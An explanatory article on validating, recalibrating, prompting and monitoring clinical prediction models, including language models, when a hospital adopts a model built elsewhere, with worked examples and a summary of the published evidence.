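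The result also depends on how scores are counted. *Wong and colleagues* mostly judged each hospital stay by its highest score, but a nurse sees a stream of separate scores. When they judged every score separately over the whole stay, Emory's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.76. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises most studies of such models for not validating them comprehensively.

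All four systems had fitted the model, so the study cannot show how the model would perform without fitting. Doctors could also see the alerts, which may have prompted some of them to order the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the effect by hiding the model's scores from clinicians.

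### A model that recognised the hospital

Models can also learn a hospital's habits from images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three American institutions. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from an outside institution than on new images from their own.

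The researchers also trained a network to identify where an X-ray came from. It was correct more than 99.9% of the time for two of the institutions, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was much more common in Mount Sinai's images, so a network could improve its diagnoses by recognising the hospital.

A model can raise its AUC on pooled images by recognizing which hospital each one came from. Suppose one hospital supplies 1,000 images, 300 of which show pneumonia, and another supplies 1,000, 10 of which do. A model that ignores the lungs and gives every image from the first hospital a higher score has an AUC of 0.78 on the combined set. It would be useless for detecting pneumonia at a third hospital or within either of the first two.

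Zech and colleagues checked this by making pneumonia ten times as common in one hospital's training images as in the other's. The networks did better on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from the third institution.

If hospital A and another hospital pool their records to train an admission model, the model could recognise each hospital from some trivial detail, such as the name of a laboratory test, and reproduce its usual admission rate. This would improve the model's score on a random tenth of the pooled records but would not help at hospital B. Hospital B could detect the problem only through external validation, which tests the model on records from a hospital outside the pool.

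Models do sometimes perform well at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, in four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. It performed strongly across 205,005 encounters. The setting may have helped, since Epic's second version also did best in emergency departments. At Mass General Brigham, that version's AUC was 0.88 at academic hospitals, 0.90 at community hospitals and 0.89 at small rural "critical access" hospitals. But its training records came from the same health system, so this is weaker evidence that a model can work at a new institution.

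### Is any model ever validated?

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a good validation result is evidence about only one setting in one period, because patients and methods of measurement differ between places and change over time. They want more validation, because only repeated studies can show how much performance varies.

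Joseph Futoma and colleagues went further in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2020, calling generalisability a myth. They argued that requiring a model to work everywhere can lead developers to give up strong performance at one hospital for mediocre performance at many. A model that relies on one hospital's habits may be very useful there.

Patel and colleagues recommend that every hospital at least run a model silently on its own patients before using it. The evidence on Epic's models mostly supports this. In the 2023 study, AUCs at the nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, or from nearly worthless to mediocre. If Hospital B were a random draw from the same population, the AUC there would have an 80% chance of falling in that range.

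Broad validation is still useful, partly because small hospitals have too few cases to learn much alone. If 5% of patients have the outcome, 1,000 patients include 50 cases, and an estimated AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. Fitting Epic's second version takes 35,000 encounters, which could be several years' worth at a hospital like B. Studies at many hospitals can also show which hospital characteristics, such as a large share of cancer patients, are associated with poor performance, and B can check for those characteristics before it has any results of its own.

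A local test can also miss problems with local norms because it scores the model against local records. If B's doctors overlook sepsis in very old patients, a model that overlooks it too will pass. Results from other hospitals, with a shared definition of the outcome, could reveal the problem. Dutta and colleagues call for standardised evaluations across several definitions because studies that each use their own are hard to compare. A shared definition can still depend on doctors' orders, so B should also have clinicians from elsewhere review a sample of its records, including those of patients who never had a culture.

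B therefore needs both kinds of evidence. It can use broad studies to decide whether a model is worth trying and what to watch for. It also needs to test the model locally before the model influences anyone's care, and to repeat that test whenever its patients, its practice or the model changes. If the model performs poorly, B may still be able to recalibrate or retrain it.

### What the law asks about the setting of use

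Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. This seems to cover differences in admission practice, but the Act does not specify how closely the data must match a particular hospital. The duty also falls on the system's provider, who may know little about B.

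The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, which include triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

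American rules have concentrated on disclosure. From January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 required developers of certified health record software to give users information about each predictive tool they supplied with it, including how relevant its training data are to the intended setting and details of any external testing. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements. An American hospital in B's position would be wise to require the same information in its contract, and also to ask which actions, by doctors at which hospitals, produced the outcome the model predicts.

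## Adapting the model to the new site

Suppose Hospital B's doctors have labelled 250 patients, and A's model agrees with them less often than B had hoped. B can adjust the model in several ways, and should usually start with the one that needs the least local information, because every extra quantity it estimates from a few hundred labels adds error. It should also set aside perhaps 100 of the labels for testing, since an adjustment tends to look better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones.

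| Remedy | What B needs | Difference it repairs | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Its own weighing of needed against needless admissions | The hospitals weigh errors differently, but the same record carries the same risk | Patients just below the threshold need intensive care much more or less often than their scores suggest |
| Shift the intercept | The share of patients its doctors would admit | B's doctors are stricter or more lenient about everyone | The average is right, but high scores are too high and low scores too low, or the reverse |
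| Refit the slope | Labels for patients with low, middling and high scores | B's verdicts follow the same ranking but depend on it more or less strongly | Scores are still wrong for a particular group, such as patients over 80 |
| Retrain | Hundreds or thousands of labels | B's doctors rank patients differently | The model fits the labels it learned from but not the ones B set aside |

If none of these works, B can decline to deploy the model.

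### Adjusting the scores

Changing the threshold suits a model of patients' risk, but often not a model of A's verdicts, for the reasons given earlier. B can check its threshold of 0.30 by following patients who score just below it, because they stay on the ward. If only 15% of them turn out to need intensive care, a score of 0.30 means a lower risk at B than at A, and changing the threshold alone is not enough.

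The intercept is the constant that a model adds to every patient's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the model's scores for B's patients average 0.38, but B's doctors would admit only 24% of them. The corresponding log-odds are ln(0.38/0.62) = −0.49 and ln(0.24/0.76) = −1.15. B would therefore lower the intercept by about 0.66, which roughly halves every patient's odds.

This is exact only if the patients all have similar scores. Suppose 70% of them score 0.20 and 30% score 0.80, which also averages 0.38. Lowering the log-odds by 0.66 changes these scores to 0.11 and 0.67, for an average of 0.28 instead of 0.24. To reach 0.24, the log-odds must fall by 0.98. Software can find this amount by fitting a logistic regression that gives the model's log-odds a fixed weight of 1 and estimates only the intercept.

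The number of labels limits how precisely the shift can be estimated. With 100 labels, an admission rate of 24% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so an estimated shift of 0.66 could plausibly be as low as 0.2 or as high as 1.1. With 400 labels, the range narrows to about 0.4 to 0.9.

An intercept shift cannot help if the average is already right. Suppose half of B's patients score 0.10 and half score 0.90, while B's doctors would admit 25% of the first group and 75% of the second. Both averages are 50%, but the scores are too extreme. This could happen if B's doctors disagree with one another more than A's specialists do. B can then fit

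new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds,

where a is the intercept and b is the slope. In this example, a is 0 and b is 0.5, which corrects both groups exactly.

### When the two hospitals rank patients differently

Suppose the model scores the 88-year-old woman with pneumonia at 0.70 and a 60-year-old man with a milder case at 0.50, but B's doctors would admit 30% of patients like her and 50% of patients like him. Her score will still be higher than his after lowering the intercept or applying any positive slope, so no cut-off can admit him without also admitting her. The AUC also stays the same, because these adjustments don't change how the model ranks patients.

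If B's doctors differ from A's specialists only about the very old, B can fit a separate intercept for patients over 80. Lowering these patients' log-odds by 1.69 moves the woman's score from 0.70 to 0.30 and leaves the man's at 0.50. B needs only enough labels from patients over 80 to estimate this one number. The adjustment will fail if B's doctors also rank these patients in a different order than A's specialists do, for example by frailty instead of oxygen level.

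B could also keep A's score as one input to a new model and add a few variables that its doctors consider important, such as frailty. This needs far fewer labels than starting again, because it keeps the judgments that A's specialists and B's doctors share. B should compare the new model with a simple intercept shift on the 100 patients it set aside. That is too few patients to detect an improvement of two or three points, and if B finds no clear improvement, the simpler model is the better choice.

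B should decline to deploy the model if even the best version disagrees with B's doctors much more than they disagree with each other, or if it needs more labels than they have time to provide. If the model works only for patients under 80, B could limit its use to them. Refusing the model may not keep AI out of the hospital, so B should also ask its doctors which AI tools they use. In a December 2025 lecture reported by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, the Harvard researcher Isaac Kohane said many doctors already use AI tools without their health systems' knowledge or oversight.

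### Instructing a language model

If A's model is a language model, B can also change the model's advice by describing B's norm in the prompt or including some of B's labelled cases as examples. Both methods leave the model itself unchanged, whereas fine-tuning continues its training on B's labels and adjusts its internal numbers.

A description of the norm can be quite general. *ALIGN* (2025) presents software that prompts language models doing medical triage to favour a chosen attribute, such as fairness, risk aversion or following protocol. Examples help when doctors can't put their norm into words, but a model may not pick up the intended pattern.

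*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) was an early study that tested the use of examples. The task was to decide which of two patients should get a doctor's only free appointment the next day. Kohane judged 200 pairs of imaginary patients, and his verdicts served as the standard. Three language models then judged the same pairs three times each, first without help and then after reading his verdicts on 100 other pairs.

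His Alignment Compliance Index (ACI) measures how much the examples helped:

ACI = (C after − C before) + λ × (P after − P before).

C is the model's average agreement with the standard, and P is the average agreement between the model's repeated runs. Kohane measured both with Cohen's kappa and set λ to 1 so C and P counted equally.

| Model | Agreement with Kohane, before and after | Agreement between runs, before and after | ACI |
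|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17, 0.26 | −0.14, 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23, 0.14 | 0.26, 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17, 0.05 | 0.09, −0.16 | −0.37 |

The examples raised GPT-4o's agreement by 0.09, which was less than the typical variation between its runs, and made the other two models worse. Some of the disagreement may have come from close calls, since kappa before the examples was 0.22 to 0.34 on pairs Kohane had marked as easy and 0.01 to 0.11 on hard ones.

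In another test, the patients came from three groups that differed clearly in how ill they were. Claude agreed with Kohane perfectly even without examples. Kohane then changed the standard so that anyone with eye pain went first, as an unusual hospital rule might require. Claude's agreement fell to 0.31 and stayed there after it received 81 examples. With the examples, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.25 to 0.17, and Gemini's rose from about 0.01 to 0.08.

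The index can also be misleading. The highest value in the study, 1.07, came from telling GPT-4o to choose the patient who stood to gain more years of healthy life. The model's answers became identical across runs, but its agreement with Kohane fell from 0.17 to 0.09. A hospital that uses the index should therefore report its two parts separately.

Newer models are much more consistent. Chandak and colleagues found that most of the models they tested nearly always repeated their answers to ethical dilemmas. They also rewrote the sentences in each case that expressed somebody's values. Asking the original question again changed 3% of three models' decisions, rewording those sentences changed fewer than 9%, and reversing the values changed 23%. The models therefore respond to values stated in a case, but Chandak and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model can adopt a different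 set of priorities on demand.

The evidence is now fairly good for one kind of priority. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) told models in plain words how serious it was to miss an emergency compared with sending someone to hospital needlessly. They used written cases from a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, had caught only 48% of emergencies. Each model estimated the probability of an emergency in one query and made a recommendation in another. The researchers could then work out which relative weight of the two errors best explained the recommendations and compare it with the weight they had stated.

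GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, as did DeepSeek's models when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's models and GPT-5-mini hardly responded to the ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the ratio was extreme. When no ratio was stated, the priorities implied by the recommendations depended on the model and how much it reasoned.

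To use this method, B could tell a model that failing to admit a patient who needs intensive care is about 2.3 times as serious as a needless admission, based on B's 7-to-3 ratio. Or B could ask only for probabilities and apply a threshold itself. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives the lowest weighted error on a modest sample of local cases. This works only if the model ranks patients well. The models in this study did, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, but real patients could be harder to rank, since the main test included only 64 emergencies, which seem to be four written cases in 16 versions each.

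### The Human Values Project

A hospital would need less local testing if it could look up how models compare with doctors and patients like its own. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) proposed an international effort to collect such data. Its main component, a Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record both what professionals and laypeople decide in many clinical settings and what they think the decision should be.

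Harvard Medical School's Department of Biomedical Informatics leads the project. According to Mount Sinai, the project aims to measure how AI models respond to ethical dilemmas by default and how far people can change those responses. Harvard Magazine mentions rural India and cities in China and America as intended settings.

No data from the planned international study seem to be public yet. Chandak, Kohane and colleagues have released the nearest substitute, which includes their dilemmas, the physicians' anonymised answers, the models' responses and the code. B's doctors could answer the same dilemmas and compare their answers with the American panel's, but they would learn little about ordinary admissions.

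### Getting more from each local label

Three recent methods are meant to reduce how much input a new site needs from its own people. None has been tested on transferring experts' labels between hospitals.

One approach is to learn how groups differ. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) builds on the observation that a language model may not accurately predict how many people like sports cars but can predict that younger people like them more. The researchers first fine-tune a model on a small sample of survey answers. They then pool many pairs of groups that differ in only one characteristic, such as living in a city instead of the countryside, to estimate how answers change with that characteristic. Finally, they train the model further so that its predictions match these differences, which lets a small group's estimate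 draw on data from larger ones.

On five surveys, the method matched the accuracy of the raw data with 53% to 69% fewer real answers. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced error by 18% to 21% on new questions but by only 7% to 12% on new populations. Huang and colleagues explain that the differences between groups may not be the same in a new population. This is the difficulty at B. If A's specialists admit patients over 85 slightly less often than younger ones, the method would assume a similarly small drop at B, where doctors are much more reluctant to admit the very old.

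Asking about whole policies instead of individual patients can also reduce the number of questions needed. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) asked people to compare donor-heart allocation policies by their overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and fairness. It assumed that each person values a policy by a weighted sum of these results. Each answer rules out some weights, and the next question depends on which weights remain. About 40 questions per person were enough.

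The researchers then searched for the policy that scored highest under the participants' combined weights. It achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy. The new policy had an advantage because the researchers had designed it for those weights. But it also did better on nearly every separate result, a comparison that does not depend on the weights.

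B could find its threshold in a similar way. Suppose that out of every 100 patients, one admission rule misses 2 who need intensive care and admits 20 needlessly, while another misses 6 and admits 10 needlessly. A doctor who prefers the second rule thinks 4 extra missed patients are less bad than 10 extra needless admissions, so a missed patient counts for less than 2.5 needless admissions. If the same doctor would prefer the first rule to one that misses 7 and admits 10 needlessly, a missed patient counts for more than 2. These two answers put the threshold between 0.29 and 0.33. B still needs a good model of risk to apply it.

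B could also choose advice that would be acceptable under many possible mixes of preferences. In the earlier example of three care plans, one group of specialists favours full intensive care and the other favours a two-day trial. Suppose B knows only that the first group makes up between 40% and 80% of its doctors. The Borda count for full intensive care could then be as low as 0.40, while the trial's would be at least 0.60, so the trial is the safer choice.

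Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, trained models to do well under the worst plausible mix of preferences. In one experiment, three simulated groups preferred detailed, concise or balanced continuations of film reviews. The researchers compared their method with training for an equal mix of the groups, then varied the mix. Their method was preferred under 77% to 99% of the mixes, depending on the settings, but these figures don't show how large its advantage was. In a separate test on small artificial games, models trained to handle large changes in preferences did worse than ordinary ones when preferences had changed only a little.

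Hedging can protect B only against mixes of views already found among A's specialists. If none of them shares the norm of B's doctors, no mix of their views will represent it.

### Labels that copy errors or the model's own advice

Retraining on B's labels makes the model agree with B's doctors whether or not they are right. If they overlook sepsis in very old patients, as in the earlier example, the retrained model will miss it too, and the change will look like an improvement on a test of agreement.

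Before retraining, B should therefore review the cases where its doctors and A's model disagreed, and find out what happened to the patients who stayed on the ward. It can drop labels that its own doctors now consider mistaken and keep those that reflect a norm it has deliberately chosen. It could also keep A's original model running in the background and review any new disagreements from time to time.

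After deployment, B's doctors may also start to follow the model's advice, as some of the New Jersey oncologists followed Watson's, and their labels will then reflect it. Suppose B's doctors would agree with the model on 76% of patients if they judged independently, but defer to it in half of the remaining cases. Measured agreement would rise to 88% without any improvement in the model. If B retrains on these labels, half of the ones that could have corrected the model will instead repeat its advice.

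To avoid this, B could choose one patient in ten at random and have the doctor record a judgment before the model's advice appears. The doctor still sees the advice afterwards, so the patient loses nothing. B should use only these blind labels to test and retrain the model.

Even blind judgments may drift if doctors have spent a year reading the model's advice. B can check by having the doctors relabel some of the original 250 patients, whose first labels date from before deployment. If their judgments have moved towards the model's, they may have learned something from it or simply become used to it. The new labels cannot show which, so B should ask the doctors for their reasons and compare the changed judgments with patients' outcomes.

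### What to monitor

B can monitor some things without labels, such as patients' ages and diagnoses, missing test results, the average score and the share of patients the model would admit. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to look more closely, but B needs the blind labels to detect a change in its norm.

B should not react to every fluctuation in the agreement rate. If it collects 50 blind labels a month and expects 76% agreement, chance alone can move the monthly figure by about 12 points in either direction. With 150 labels over three months, the margin is about 7 points, so a quarterly figure below 69% would be a good reason for a full check. B should also have a second doctor judge some of the same patients. If the two doctors also agree with each other less often than before, the cases may have become harder.

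B needs separate figures for its oldest patients, as it did in its first test. It should also count the patients whom the model would have kept on the ward but who later needed an emergency transfer to intensive care. A rise in that number should prompt a review even if the doctors agreed with the model every time.

Some events should trigger a new check even if no figure has changed yet. These include opening or closing intensive care beds, adopting a new guideline, changing laboratory equipment or the record system, and replacing several senior doctors. Any change to the model, its instructions or its reasoning setting should also trigger a check, since Yamin and colleagues found that changing the reasoning setting alone can change how a model weighs the two kinds of error. B should run the new version on its test patients and keep using the old one until the results are in.
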